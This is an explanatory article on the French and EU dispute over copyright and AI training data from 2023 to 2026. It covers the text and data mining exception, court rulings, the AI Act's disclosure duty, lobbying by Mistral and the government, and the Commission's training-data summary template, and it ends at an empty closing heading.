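# The French dispute over copyright and AI training data, 2023–2026

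## What does copyright law let AI developers do with French works?

The French dispute over copyright and AI training data concerns the use of books, songs, films, press articles and other protected works to build generative AI models. French authors' societies, publishers, producers and press groups want developers to disclose the works they use and pay for them. Developers, including France's Mistral, answer that European law already permits the copying that training requires. The dispute began in 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, and has since reached the French parliament. The Senate passed a bill, but the National Assembly ran out of time to debate it on 19 November 2026. Much of the dispute is about whether developers need permission to train on a work.

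### The parties

Copyright belongs in principle to authors. Performers, producers and press publishers hold neighbouring rights, which are similar to copyright. Few of these rights holders negotiate alone. Many entrust their rights to a collecting society, which licenses works and collects payment for all its members, and others act through a professional body. The table lists the organisations that recur in the dispute, with the technology associations in the last three rows.

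| Organisation | Whom it represents |
|---|---|
| SACEM | Songwriters, composers and music publishers (collecting society) |
| SACD | Playwrights, choreographers, screenwriters and directors of fiction (collecting society) |
| Scam | Authors of documentaries, radio programmes and journalism (collecting society) |
| SGDL | Writers of books |
| SNE | Book publishers |
| Numeum | Software publishers and IT services companies |
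| France Digitale | Start-ups and the funds that invest in them |
| AFNUM | Makers of digital equipment, such as phones, televisions and network hardware |

Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, develops large language models and the assistant Le Chat. It speaks for itself as well as through the associations. Within the government, the culture ministry, which is responsible for copyright, has stood closer to the rights holders, while the economy ministry, which is responsible for industry and digital policy, has stood closer to Mistral. The Conseil supérieur de la propriété littéraire et artistique (CSPLA) advises the culture ministry on copyright and commissions reports from legal scholars, but does not make decisions.

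### Why training involves copying

To train a language model, a developer first collects text, either by running a crawler, a program that visits web pages and downloads them, or by obtaining a collection that someone else has assembled. According to Verfassungsblog (2025), a legal blog, the developer then usually copies the material into a data set, formats it, and processes it during training and testing. In that last step, software cuts the text into short fragments called tokens. The model predicts the next token in a passage, and the software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the error. The finished model consists of these weights. It does not store songs or novels as files, although it can retain some passages closely enough to repeat them.

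Article 2 of the EU's 2001 copyright directive gives authors the exclusive right to authorise or prohibit reproduction of their works, whether temporary or permanent, in whole or in part. This right covers a copy on an AI developer's server even if the public never sees it, so the developer needs either a licence or a legal exception.

### The text and data mining exception

AI developers rely on the exception for text and data mining in Article 4 of the 2019 EU copyright directive. The directive defines text and data mining as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information, including patterns, trends and correlations. Article 4 lets commercial companies as well as researchers copy works for this purpose without paying the rights holder, and keep the copies for as long as the mining requires.

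The permission has two conditions. First, the developer must have lawful access to the work. A page open to every visitor or a subscription would ordinarily provide this, but a pirated file would not. Second, the rights holder must not have opted out, which under Article 4 means expressly reserving the work "in an appropriate manner", such as by machine-readable means for online content. France included both the exception and the opt-out in Article L. 122-5-3 of its intellectual property code.

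Copyright normally requires users to ask permission before copying a work. Article 4 reverses this with an opt-out, so a work is open to mining unless its rights holder opts out. Under an opt-in system, developers would need permission before copying. In *Présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels par les fournisseurs d'intelligence artificielle*, a report on the pending bill for the National Assembly's culture committee, Maurel (2026) calls for EU law to return to express prior authorisation.

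### SACEM's opt-out of October 2023

On 12 October 2023 SACEM announced that it was opting its repertoire out of the data mining exception in Article L. 122-5-3. Anyone who wanted to mine its members' works would have to ask for authorisation and negotiate terms. Complete Music Update's *SACEM formally opts out of European data mining exception* (2023) reports that SACEM's chief executive, Cécile Rap-Veber, said the aim was neither to ban AI nor to slow it down. SACEM wanted to sell licences, which developers have no reason to buy while the exception applies.

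Crawlers do not check press statements for opt-outs, but they can read a file called robots.txt, in which a website's operator lists the parts that automated visitors should not enter. SACEM can write such a file for its own site, but its members' songs and lyrics also appear on streaming services, video platforms and lyrics sites run by other companies. The file applies only to addresses on one website, so it does not cover copies of a song elsewhere. Metadata embedded in a recording could stay with it across sites, but developers would have to agree on a format and look for it. Wolters Kluwer's *AI data mining*, a commentary on the announcement, pointed out that no standardised way of opting out existed at the time. It is therefore debatable whether a collecting society's general declaration is an "appropriate manner" of reserving rights in millions of works online.

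The same Wolters Kluwer commentary considered it far from obvious that SACEM could opt out on its members' behalf. Members grant the society exclusive performance and reproduction rights over all their present and future works, and SACEM appears to have assumed that these include the right to opt out. It might need specific authorisation from its members before licensing their works for AI. Otherwise, songwriters who want no part in AI could find that the society has licensed their works for it.

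Even if SACEM reserved its rights perfectly, it could not check whether developers complied, because the copying happens on their servers. A model's output is not reliable evidence either. A model may train on a song and never repeat a line of it, and any line it does repeat could have come from a licensed source or a page that quoted the song. ChatGPT had also been public for almost a year when SACEM opted out in October 2023, and a later reservation does not obviously make earlier copying unlawful. Developers' secrecy about their training data, which Maurel describes as one of the main findings of a Senate report, prevents rights holders from knowing whether developers have used their works. The AI Act's disclosure duty is one response to that secrecy.

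### Does the exception cover generative AI?

In January 2026 Mistral's director of public affairs, Audrey Herblin-Stoop, told a parliamentary inquiry that the exception "is a system that allows us to train" (quoted in Maurel). Rights holders dispute this on several grounds, which vary considerably in strength and scope.

They first object that the exception is older than the technology. The EU adopted the directive in April 2019, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so legislators had no chance to consider how chatbots would affect authors. This is a fair criticism of how the EU made the rule, but a weaker argument about what the rule now means. Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose AI models (models that can do many different tasks) to have a policy for respecting opt-outs made under Article 4. That duty would have little purpose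 if Article 4 did not apply to training. Maurel, who describes the developers' conduct as plunder, accepts that the Act seems to confirm their reading.

The objection about pirate libraries is stronger. These websites offer copied books without permission, so a developer that downloads from them does not meet the condition of lawful access, whatever the exception may cover. Maurel cites the American proceedings against Anthropic, in which it emerged in 2025 that the company had taken millions of books from libraries such as LibGen. But the objection applies only to material obtained this way, so it does not help a newspaper whose articles were free to read or a publisher whose books the developer bought.

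The objection with the widest reach comes from the three-step test, a limit on all copyright exceptions found in the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, and in the EU's 2001 directive. An exception may apply:

1. only in certain special cases,
2. where it does not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and
3. where it does not unreasonably prejudice the legitimate interests of the rights holder.

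Alexandra Bensamoun, a law professor, questioned whether all three conditions are met in a report for the CSPLA in June 2025. She asked whether a use can be a "special case" when it is massive and spreads everywhere, whether free use under the exception competes with a licensing market that might otherwise develop, and whether absorbing works and then producing outputs that imitate an artist's style harms the artist's legitimate interests. She left these questions open, but if the answers favoured rights holders, lawful access would no longer protect developers, and rights holders would not need to opt out.

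### What the courts have said

In Germany, rights holders have won a case on a narrower point. GEMA, the German counterpart of SACEM, sued OpenAI over song lyrics that ChatGPT could reproduce. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court found that the models themselves contained the lyrics. According to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*, the judges relied on the probabilities the model gave to successive tokens of the lyrics, which were often close to 100%. They concluded that memorisation is a reproduction, and that the text and data mining exception does not cover it because a copy that stays in the finished model is no longer used for mining. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the court ordered OpenAI to disclose the extent of these reproductions and the revenue from them, and to compensate GEMA.

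Accounts of the ruling differ on how much it excludes from the exception. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, writes that the exception covers creating the training data but not training the model. Mondaq links the exclusion to memorisation. Under this narrower reading, the owners of most French works would gain little, because most works leave no retrievable copy in a model. The judgment is not final. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court.

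The Munich judges saw no need to consult the EU Court of Justice, whose interpretation of EU law binds national courts. A Hungarian court, however, referred four questions to it on 3 April 2025, two about training and two about a chatbot's answers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*. Like Company, which runs several Hungarian news sites, had sued Google over its chatbot Gemini. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publisher relies on the neighbouring right of press publishers and confirmed at the hearing that it claims no copyright in the articles. Its example was an article about a singer who hoped to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Gemini's summary described a pool and gave its dimensions, though the article mentioned no pool.

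In his opinion of 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the Court not to answer the training questions. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he found no evidence that Google had trained on Like Company's articles. He also considered that training is in any case not an "online use" of a press publication, which is all that the publishers' right covers. French rights holders also have difficulty proving use, which the proposed presumption of use is meant to relieve.

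Szpunar (2026), in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, nevertheless considers the exception for completeness and concludes that, as a rule, it permits training on protected works without a licence. He accepts that training involves reproduction but finds that it passes each part of the three-step test, even though he grants much of the rights holders' economic case. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Schrepel (2026) counts 34 premises about the market in the opinion, 18 of them without a source. Among them are the statements that a market for training licences already exists and that free training would reduce licensing revenue. Bensamoun's second question rested on much the same facts, so the disagreement is now about whether such a loss counts in law as a conflict with normal exploitation.

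Szpunar was more favourable to publishers on the chatbot's answers. In his view, a chatbot that retrieves an article from the web may infringe the publisher's right if it bypasses a paywall or another effective barrier, or if its answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. Anyone may still use the facts in the article. He also rejected Google's argument that a publisher consents to such use by leaving its articles freely accessible online.

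Szpunar thinks that publishers who can block crawlers have a strong bargaining position. Schrepel disputes this, citing the opinion itself. Google uses the same bots for search and for its chatbot, so a publisher that blocks them may lose visibility in search results. Google replies that it offers publishers many controls, including a way to object to the use of their content, according to AFP's *La justice européenne appelée à trancher sur les atteintes à la presse* (2026). If Schrepel is right, a newspaper can have a legally valid way to opt out but lose too much search visibility to use it.

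The opinion does not bind the judges, though they usually follow the Advocate General's advice. AFP expects a judgment within about six months of the opinion. If the judges also set the training questions aside, as he did, French courts will still have no binding answer on whether the exception covers generative AI.

### Training outside Europe

The discussion so far assumes that EU law governs the copying, but much of the training takes place elsewhere. The CSPLA has devoted a report to private international law, the rules by which a court decides which country's law applies to a cross-border dispute. Under the EU's Rome II regulation, courts decide intellectual property disputes by the law of the country for which the claimant seeks protection. French copyright protects a work against acts in France, and American copyright against acts in the United States. MLex's *If EU copyright and AI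 rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) explains that training abroad therefore falls under local law, even when the developer later releases the model in Europe. A company that copies a French song onto a server in California can plead fair use, a flexible American defence, even though SACEM has opted out under the French code.

Recital 106 of the AI Act, by contrast, implies that anyone offering a general-purpose AI model in the EU must comply with EU copyright rules wherever the training took place, so that developers gain nothing by moving it abroad. The copyright scholar João Pedro Quintais, cited by MLex, thinks the recital adds more confusion than clarity. A recital explains a law but does not by itself create obligations. The two positions may be compatible if regulators enforce respect for opt-outs as a condition of selling a model in Europe, but a French author has no infringement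 claim over copies made in America. Szpunar also discusses training outside the EU, but as one of the hypothetical matters, on some of which he offers only a provisional view.

The Munich ruling suggests a way for rights holders to invoke European law against some models trained elsewhere. If a model contains a copy of a work, storing the model on a European server is an act in Europe, wherever the training happened. The court therefore forbade OpenAI to store the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany, according to Hogan Lovells. For works that a model has not memorised, the outcome still depends on where the model was trained. A developer that trains in France must honour French opt-outs under French copyright law, while an American competitor that trains in the United States can argue that it need not.

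## Why did France resist disclosure rules that its cultural industries wanted?

The French government hoped Mistral would become a European rival to American AI companies, and its economy ministry feared that a public account of training data would reveal the company's trade secrets. Rights holders wanted that account because they had no other way to find out whether developers had used their works or respected their opt-outs. The two sides disputed a few lines of the AI Act from spring 2023 until the EU adopted it in May 2024.

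### The European Parliament's draft

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 as a product safety law, with strict rules only for risky uses of AI. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament added duties for the developers of the underlying models. Under Article 28b(4) of its text, adopted in June 2023, developers of generative models would have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

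The Parliament then had to agree on a final text with the Council, which represents the member states, in talks that the Commission also attended. Such talks are private, so most accounts of them rely on leaked papers, freedom of information requests and unnamed officials. *Byte by byte* (2023), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, draws on papers that American companies sent to governments. Microsoft called the copyright summary "disproportionate and burdensome", Google called it "unnecessary and difficult to implement", and Meta argued that the Act was "not the right place to regulate copyright".

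### What rights holders asked for

On 29 September 2023, some 70 French organisations wrote to the prime minister, Élisabeth Borne. The signatories included SACEM, SACD, Scam, SGDL and SNE, along with film producers, press publishers, booksellers and performers' unions. Their letter (Collectif de la création et des industries culturelles, 2023) welcomed the Parliament's article but called a summary greatly insufficient. It asked that developers keep a detailed list of the works used, with the source of each, and make it available to rights holders. It also urged France to support the article in the negotiations and not to rally other member states against it.

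The signatories described generative AI services as "black boxes". They wanted to enforce existing copyright rules against unlawful copying, ignored opt-outs and companies that take over data sets built for research, and did not ask for new ones. They also hoped the list would help them obtain payment.

They said developers could easily keep such records. That is plausible for books or recordings obtained as separate files, but less so for material from the web. A crawler can record the address of each page it downloads, but a page may contain several works with different owners and often doesn't name those owners. A list of addresses would have been much easier to produce than the list of works requested in the letter.

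### What the technology companies wanted

Numeum replied publicly on 27 November 2023, nine days before what negotiators expected to be the last round of talks. In *Intelligence artificielle*, the association argued that copyright had no place in a product safety law. It warned that a hasty "AI Copyright Act" would hurt small European companies first, and called for an impact study and a debate among experts before any new rule. It also thought the 2019 directive already protected rights holders, and cited as evidence the number who had recently opted out.

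But those opt-outs showed only that rights holders could object, and disclosure was meant to reveal whether developers complied. Numeum's procedural argument was stronger, because the Commission wrote its proposal before ChatGPT existed and could hardly have studied what a copyright summary would cost the developers of such models.

The start-up association France Digitale proposed a statutory licence, with a charge collected automatically on AI software, according to musiquesactuelles.fr. This would make AI companies pay, whereas Numeum wanted to leave the existing rules alone. Collecting the charge would not require anyone to know which works a model had used.

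Mistral's objection was narrower than Numeum's. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said in an interview that the Act should not force him to disclose business secrets, because this would compromise the company's know-how and competitiveness (Corporate Europe Observatory, 2024). He did not argue there that copyright should stay out of the Act, and he told *Le Monde* that the final version was "perfectly manageable for us". Paperjam's *Luxembourg held up as an example by Arthur Mensch* reports his broader complaint that regulation, including copyright law, favours large American companies because they can more easily afford to comply.

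### The government's campaign in Brussels

In autumn 2023 France, Germany and Italy asked the EU to replace binding rules on AI models with codes of conduct. Bertuzzi (2024), who covered the negotiations for the news site Euractiv, writes that the three governments did not want to hold back promising companies such as Mistral and its German counterpart, Aleph Alpha. Their proposal covered far more than copyright, but it would also have made the copyright summary voluntary.

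The Parliament insisted on binding rules. In December, after 36 hours of negotiation, the two sides agreed on transparency duties for all general-purpose AI models and further duties for the most powerful ones. The law firm DDG noted that the deal kept the Parliament's transparency requirements despite the three governments' position.

France kept trying to change the deal. In late January 2024, days before the member states' ambassadors were due to vote, *Le Monde* reported that the government still objected to a public summary on the grounds that it would violate developers' business secrets. A government source spoke of "recettes de fabrication", or manufacturing recipes. France instead wanted a third party to centralise rights holders' requests to technology companies, according to *AI Act*, a response by COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for wider access to knowledge and culture.

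The ministries disagreed. Bertuzzi reports that the culture and interior ministries opposed the economy ministry's criticism of the Act, the former because it was concerned about rights holders and the latter because it was satisfied with the exceptions for law enforcement. The culture ministry did not air this disagreement. Electron Libre, a French trade publication highly critical of the government's line, says Rima Abdul-Malak sidestepped the subject in her last speech on it as culture minister, to an audience of authors. The publication concluded that she did not support the disclosure duty. She may equally have supported it but lost the argument within the government and been unable to say so.

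French officials tried to delay the ambassadors' vote and to gather enough opposition to win concessions or defeat the Act. They failed when Germany backed it and Italy chose not to oppose it. On 2 February 2024 France accepted the Act "with strict conditions". An EU diplomat quoted by Insurance Journal said these included balancing transparency with business secrecy, and ensuring that the rules for high-risk AI would not overload companies with paperwork.

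The conditions concerned how the EU would apply the Act and left the public summary in place. When the Council adopted the law, France repeated them in a written statement, published in the Council of the European Union's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). The statement recalled a Commission declaration of 2 February that promised a template for the summary, which was to balance "protecting business confidentiality" with "facilitating the exercise of rights by copyright holders". The culture ministry, which had lost the argument in Paris, then set up a task force to propose a template on France's behalf, according to its report for the CSPLA (2024). The ministry could therefore help to decide how much developers would disclose.

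SACD remained angry with the economy minister, Bruno Le Maire. In May 2024 Blanc, a National Rally deputy, relayed the society's criticism in a parliamentary question, *Protéger le droit d'auteur face à l'intelligence artificielle (IA)*, and added that no other member state had supported the French position. That claim fits the final weeks of negotiations, but Germany and Italy had also wanted voluntary codes in autumn 2023. The government passed the question from the economy ministry to the culture ministry, and the parliamentary term ended before either answered.

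### Would the summary have exposed trade secrets?

Article 53(1) of the final Act gives developers two copyright duties. Point (c) requires them to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including opt-outs, but not to disclose anything about their data. The trade-secrets argument therefore concerns point (d), which requires them to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". The summary must follow a template from the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models.

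Under Recital 107, the summary should take account of trade secrets and be "comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". A developer can name the main collections of data it used, such as large databases or archives, and describe its other sources in general terms. It does not have to explain how it filtered the data, weighted each source or trained the model. Those details would reveal more about how to build the model than the names of the collections would.

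COMMUNIA made the same point with a comparison to Coca-Cola, which prints its ingredients on every bottle and still keeps its recipe secret. The comparison works for sources that every developer knows, such as large public collections of web pages, but less well when the source itself is the secret. If Mistral had found an unusual archive or quietly licensed one, naming it would tell competitors where to look. Cyprus Mail's *AI companies are highly resistant to revealing what their models have been* (2024) quotes one company representative who said that seeing competitors' data sets would be "a dream come true".

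The French objection justified protecting particular entries, which recital 107 already allows for, but not keeping the whole summary from the public. The duty would also apply to OpenAI and Google, so they and Mistral would learn about each other's sources. The objection was stronger against the detailed list that rights holders had demanded in September, but that list was no longer under consideration by January 2024.

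### What a third party would have given rights holders

The main proposals differed in what developers would disclose and in who would see it.

| Proposal | What developers would disclose | Who would see it |
|---|---|---|
| European Parliament, June 2023 | A summary of the copyrighted training data | Everyone |
| Rights holders' letter, September 2023 | A detailed list of works and their sources | Rights holders |
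| French government, January 2024 | Answers to requests, in unspecified detail | Rights holders who ask, through a third party |
| Final Act, 2024 | A summary of all training content | Everyone |

The French proposal was closer to the rights holders' demand than the quarrel suggested, since their letter did not insist on a public list either. Some rights holders could even have learned more under the proposal than they do under the final Act. If the third party had access to the training data, it could have searched for a particular novel and told the publisher whether the developer had used it, without revealing anything else. When a public summary names a large collection of web pages, a novelist cannot tell from it whether the collection includes her book.

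COMMUNIA's account of the proposal mentions only a body that would centralise requests. If that body only forwarded questions, rights holders would have had to trust the developers' answers. They would also have had to ask, and an author might never do so without a reason to suspect a developer. Confirmation that a work had been used would not by itself have entitled anyone to payment, because the text and data mining exception might still have made the use lawful.

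COMMUNIA also objected that researchers, policymakers and the public would have lost the summary altogether. It thought the scheme was unworkable too, because anyone who publishes online is a rights holder and one office could not mediate for them all. This problem is less serious for members of a collecting society, which could submit thousands of works in one request, than for a blogger or photographer who has to ask alone.

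A trusted third party could have existed alongside public disclosure, but France offered it as a replacement. The idea returned in a different form in a later paper from the Assemblée nationale, which presents a trusted third party and a presumption as two ways to strengthen transparency.

### Cédric O and the generative AI committee

Many critics attributed the government's position to Cédric O, the minister responsible for digital policy from March 2019 to May 2022. In April 2023 he became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral through his consultancy, and he advised the company on public affairs until February 2024, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026), which records his testimony under oath. From September 2023 he also sat on the committee Borne had set up to advise the government on generative AI.

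The economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot chaired the committee. Its members included Mensch and representatives of Google, Meta, Renault and Dassault Systèmes, so O was not the only member with a commercial interest. At least one member, the law professor Alexandra Bensamoun, specialised in copyright. She later wrote for the CSPLA, and she describes her membership of the committee in a hearing published by Ville de Paris (2025). The committee delivered its report on national AI strategy in March 2024 and did not itself negotiate in Brussels.

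O's position was unusual because he had been barred from lobbying the government and from owning shares in technology companies. The Haute Autorité pour la transparence de la vie publique (HATVP), which checks former ministers' private work for conflicts of interest, had imposed both restrictions for three years, according to Digital Watch's *French government under scrutiny for alleged controversial Influence*. Corporate Europe Observatory writes that his Mistral shares had reportedly earned him 23 million euros.

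On 20 December 2023, the centrist senator Catherine Morin-Desailly accused Cédric O in the Sénat of using his seat on the committee to weaken the AI Act, and said he had not declared Mistral to the HATVP (Sénat, 2023). Jean-Noël Barrot, then digital minister, replied that monitoring conflicts of interest was the HATVP's job and that private interests had not dictated the French position. In June 2024 the HATVP confirmed that it had opened a file on O (Electron Libre, *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O*, 2024).

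Critics also accused O of changing sides. As a minister in 2022, he had called for more regulation, even if that made European rules differ from American ones. A year later he wrote that the Act's provisions on foundation models, the kind Mistral builds, would effectively ban European large language models. At the hearing in May 2026, he answered that his positions had not changed "one iota". He supported strict rules on risky uses of AI, such as products for children, but opposed rules on the technology itself, which he said were added to the text only in September 2023.

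The date he gave is a little late, since the Parliament had already adopted its first rules on models in June, but the rules did come after he left office. His 2022 remark is therefore weak evidence of a reversal. However, his answer does not settle the conflict of interest, which concerns his shares and his access to former colleagues, because the deputies did not ask him about either.

Mistral lobbied in Brussels, where it opened an office in the summer of 2023 with O in charge of EU relations, according to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*. Just over two months after it was founded, its representatives met the head of the Commission department for digital policy. President Emmanuel Macron also invited Mistral and another start-up, Dust, to dinner at the Élysée. According to Bertuzzi (2024), in *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*, Mistral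 was negotiating a partnership with Microsoft while it pressed for looser rules.

There is less evidence that this lobbying determined the French position. Corporate Europe Observatory cites Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, who wrote after the dinner that he had been able to say something one week and see the state announce a measure based on it the next. But Polu was describing his own experience, and he mentioned neither Mistral nor copyright in the quoted remark. O's public objections concerned the regulation of models in general. The clearest written lobbying on the copyright summary itself came from Google, Microsoft and Meta. Mensch and the government used the same trade-secrets argument, but that does not show who persuaded whom.

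The government had its own reasons to protect Mistral. Barrot told the senators that Europe had fallen behind the large American platforms and needed a lead in AI to escape their dominance. Ministers who believed this would have been wary of any rule that Mistral called a threat to its competitiveness, whether or not O had worked for the company.

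## How much must developers disclose, and can an author use it?

The AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed" summary of training content but lets the European Commission decide how much detail is sufficient. Once the Act was law, the dispute moved to the form that developers would have to fill in. Rights holders wanted to search it for their works, while developers wanted to name their main sources and describe the rest.

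### What the culture ministry's experts proposed

The culture ministry's task force had from April to November 2024 to prepare a French proposal. Alexandra Bensamoun chaired it and worked with Lionel Ferreira of the Conseil d'État (France's highest administrative court) and Frédéric Pascal, a professor of applied mathematics. They presented their report to the CSPLA on 9 December.

Bensamoun, Ferreira and Pascal (2024), in *Report Task Force on the implementation of the European regulation*, interpreted "sufficiently detailed" in light of the disclosure duty's purpose. Recital 107 of the Act states that the summary should help copyright holders "exercise and enforce their rights". They inferred that a summary has enough detail when rights holders can tell from it whether a developer used their works. They saw no technical obstacle even to a summary of billions of lines, since AI companies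 handle such volumes every day. On this reading, because the Act requires only a "summary", developers may omit their techniques, but they must still disclose the content they used.

Recital 107 gives "listing the main data collections" as an example of what developers might do, which fits poorly with a duty to list every web page. The task force replied that this is only an example and that, under the same recital, the summary should be "comprehensive in its scope". Because the recital contains both phrases, the Commission could choose either reading.

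On trade secrets, the task force agreed with COMMUNIA that developers should publish the ingredients but not the recipe. A trade secret must be secret and have commercial value because it is secret, so a developer could hardly claim one in Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. A list of addresses compiled before filtering would also not reveal which pages the developer kept, which meant that a listed page might never have reached the model. The task force accepted this and left it to the developer to show that a page had not been used if a rights holder complained.

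It conceded more on licences, where developers would state whether they had agreements with rights holders and in which sector, but would not name the rights holders.

### The industry's view

Numeum had set out a narrower reading six months earlier, in *La propriété intellectuelle à l'heure de l'intelligence artificielle générative* (2024). The association no longer argued that copyright had no place in the Act. It now described the summary as a way to make the opt-out more effective, and took its content from recital 107: a list of the main data sets and a narrative explanation of the others. It wanted the template to meet four conditions:

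1. Developers can technically comply with it.
2. It does not burden them excessively.
3. It protects trade secrets.
4. It gives rights holders enough information to exercise their opt-out.

The fourth condition is narrow, because a publisher can opt out of all future mining without knowing what anyone has copied. The publisher needs much more information to find out whether a developer ignored the opt-out, and recital 107 covers enforcing rights as well as exercising them. Numeum itself asked whether any technical process would one day make such checks possible, and it expected shared technical standards to solve the remaining problems better than new rules would.

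### What the Commission chose

The Commission published its template on 24 July 2025. The table compares it with the task force's model summary.

| Subject | CSPLA task force, December 2024 | Commission template, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Free content (public domain or open licence) | Data sets, collection method, domain names, size and type; links to sets from third parties | No separate category |
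| Other content scraped from websites | Data sets with dates, collection method, every web address with its collection date, size and type | Crawler names and behaviour, months of collection, types of website, top 10% of domain names |
| Public data sets compiled by others | Every data set with its date and, as an option, its contents by ISBN or similar identifier | Name and link for each large set, general description of the rest |
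| Private data sets from other suppliers | Same as for public data sets | Names if already publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Licensed content | Whether agreements exist, and in which sector | Whether agreements exist, and for which media |
| Users' data | Whether the developer may save prompts and train on them, and how it handles protected content in them | Whether it trained on prompts or other user data, and from which services |
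| Synthetic data (made by AI models) | Data sets with dates, models used, steps to reduce infringement | Models used, with a general description of those not on the market |
| Opt-outs | Compliance measures for each source | One description of the measures |
| Contact | A contact point for all enquiries | Developer's contact details |

The Commission required domain names and an account of how developers respect opt-outs, which was more than Numeum wanted. But it refused to require a list of works, reasoning in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) that such detail would go beyond a "summary". Open Future, a group that campaigns for open access to knowledge, responded with *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, which welcomed the structure but considered much of the detail watered down.

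A developer must name a public data set only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its kind used in training, so even very large collections can go unnamed. If a developer trains on 10 trillion tokens of text from public sets, the threshold is 300 billion tokens. Assuming a novel of 100,000 words comes to about 130,000 tokens, the developer could use a collection of two million novels and describe it in general terms without naming it.

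For websites, the developer ranks the domains it scraped by the amount of content taken from each and lists the top 10%. Small and medium-sized firms list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A large developer that scraped 3 million domains would list 300,000, while a small firm with the same crawl would need to list only 1,000.

The large developer's list might cover most of the text it scraped, because it starts with the biggest sites. An author's personal website would probably be among the 2.7 million sites it leaves out. The list also covers only sites crawled by the developer or on its behalf. Common Crawl counts as a public data set, so a developer that takes all its web pages from there names the archive and lists no domains.

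### What a novelist could find out

A novelist might find her publisher's domain on the large developer's list. The list covers only domains whose content went into training, so she would know that the developer trained on something from that site. But the site may contain only a blurb and a sample chapter, so the entry does not prove that the developer had the whole book. A pirate library's domain would be stronger evidence. It would suggest that the developer had no lawful access to the books it took from that site, though she would still have to show that hers was one of them.

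A missing domain proves even less. The developer may have scraped her website but left it off the list because it ranked too low. It may also have found her novel in Common Crawl, obtained it in a private data set, or scanned a printed copy, which developers describe in prose under "other sources" in the template.

She would have learned more from the task force's version. A dated web address would have shown that the crawler visited the page with her chapter, and whether it did so before or after she opted out. A list of ISBNs would have helped even more, because developers can obtain books in bulk without visiting a page for each one. The Commission's template gives only the first and last months of collection. If collection ended before she opted out, her opt-out will not help her. If collection began afterwards, she can argue that the developer ignored her opt-out, provided she can show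 that it copied her site.

An author could write to the developer. The Commission recommends that developers answer questions about unlisted domains, but answering is voluntary, and the answers concern domains, not individual books. The task force had seen developers tell rights holders who suspected unauthorised use to name the works and say where the developer had taken them from.

The AI Office does not check whether a developer used a particular work, so the author would have to go to court. She would bear the burden of proof there, as the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* points out. French and EU law allow judges to order the disclosure of evidence, but she would first have to persuade one that she had grounds for suspicion. A named domain could help with that but would not prove her case. She would still have to deal with the text and data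 mining exception.

### What the code of practice adds

The code of practice, published on 10 July 2025, governs developers' conduct more than what they disclose. Companies choose whether to sign it, and those that do can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Under its copyright chapter, they undertake to:

1. keep a copyright policy and put someone in charge of it, with publication of a summary encouraged but not required;
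2. avoid bypassing paywalls and other technical barriers when crawling, and exclude websites that European courts or authorities have recognised as persistent infringers on a commercial scale;
3. obey robots.txt and other widely adopted machine-readable opt-outs;
4. take proportionate technical steps to stop their models from reproducing protected training content unlawfully, and prohibit infringing uses in their terms;
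5. give rights holders a contact point and handle their complaints.

The fifth measure gives the novelist a contact for complaints, and the developer must consider hers unless it is plainly unfounded. The second measure would stop the developer from crawling a known pirate library that holds her book. But it applies only to crawling, so it does not cover a company that downloads a pirate library's whole collection as a file. Copyright law still applies to that copy, but the code adds no further protection.

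Independent experts wrote the code in several drafts. Rights holders said in March 2025 that the third draft "sets the bar so low as to provide no meaningful assistance" to them, Fortune (2025) reported. The experts then made some commitments firmer. The third draft only required companies to make "reasonable efforts" to exclude pirate websites and "best efforts" to follow opt-outs other than robots.txt, and the final text drops both qualifications.

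The experts also dropped a measure on third-party data sets from the final code. Under the first draft, companies were expected to check the copyright position of these data sets before obtaining them. By the third draft, they only had to make reasonable efforts to find out whether the crawlers behind a data set had followed robots.txt. For authors of books, this loss may outweigh the firmer wording, because a developer can obtain their work in a collection that someone else assembled.

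### Were the rights holders betrayed?

On 30 July 2025 a broad coalition of European authors, performers, publishers and producers rejected the code and the template in a joint statement. They called the outcome a betrayal of the Act's objectives and said the template would not provide enough transparency.

The complaint that the summary is not useful is largely right. Under recital 107, one aim of the summary is to help rights holders enforce their rights, but the novelist cannot tell from it whether a developer used her book. The claim that legislators had promised more is weaker. They chose the word "summary" and stated in recital 108 that the AI Office would not check compliance work by work. They gave the main data collections as their example of what to include, and the list of domains goes further than that.

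The culture minister, Rachida Dati, claimed that the code took up French positions. She may have meant those of the CSPLA task force, which wanted developers to provide a contact point, avoid pirate websites and accept opt-outs other than robots.txt. The code includes all three measures, but so did its first draft, which appeared on 14 November 2024, before the task force presented its report. The overlap therefore does not show that France obtained these measures.

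The Commission required developers to describe how they respect opt-outs, as the task force had proposed. It did not adopt the dated list of web addresses that the task force thought rights holders needed to identify the use of their works. The task force also wanted developers to verify that third-party data sets respected copyright, but the final code does not require this.

### Who has complied?

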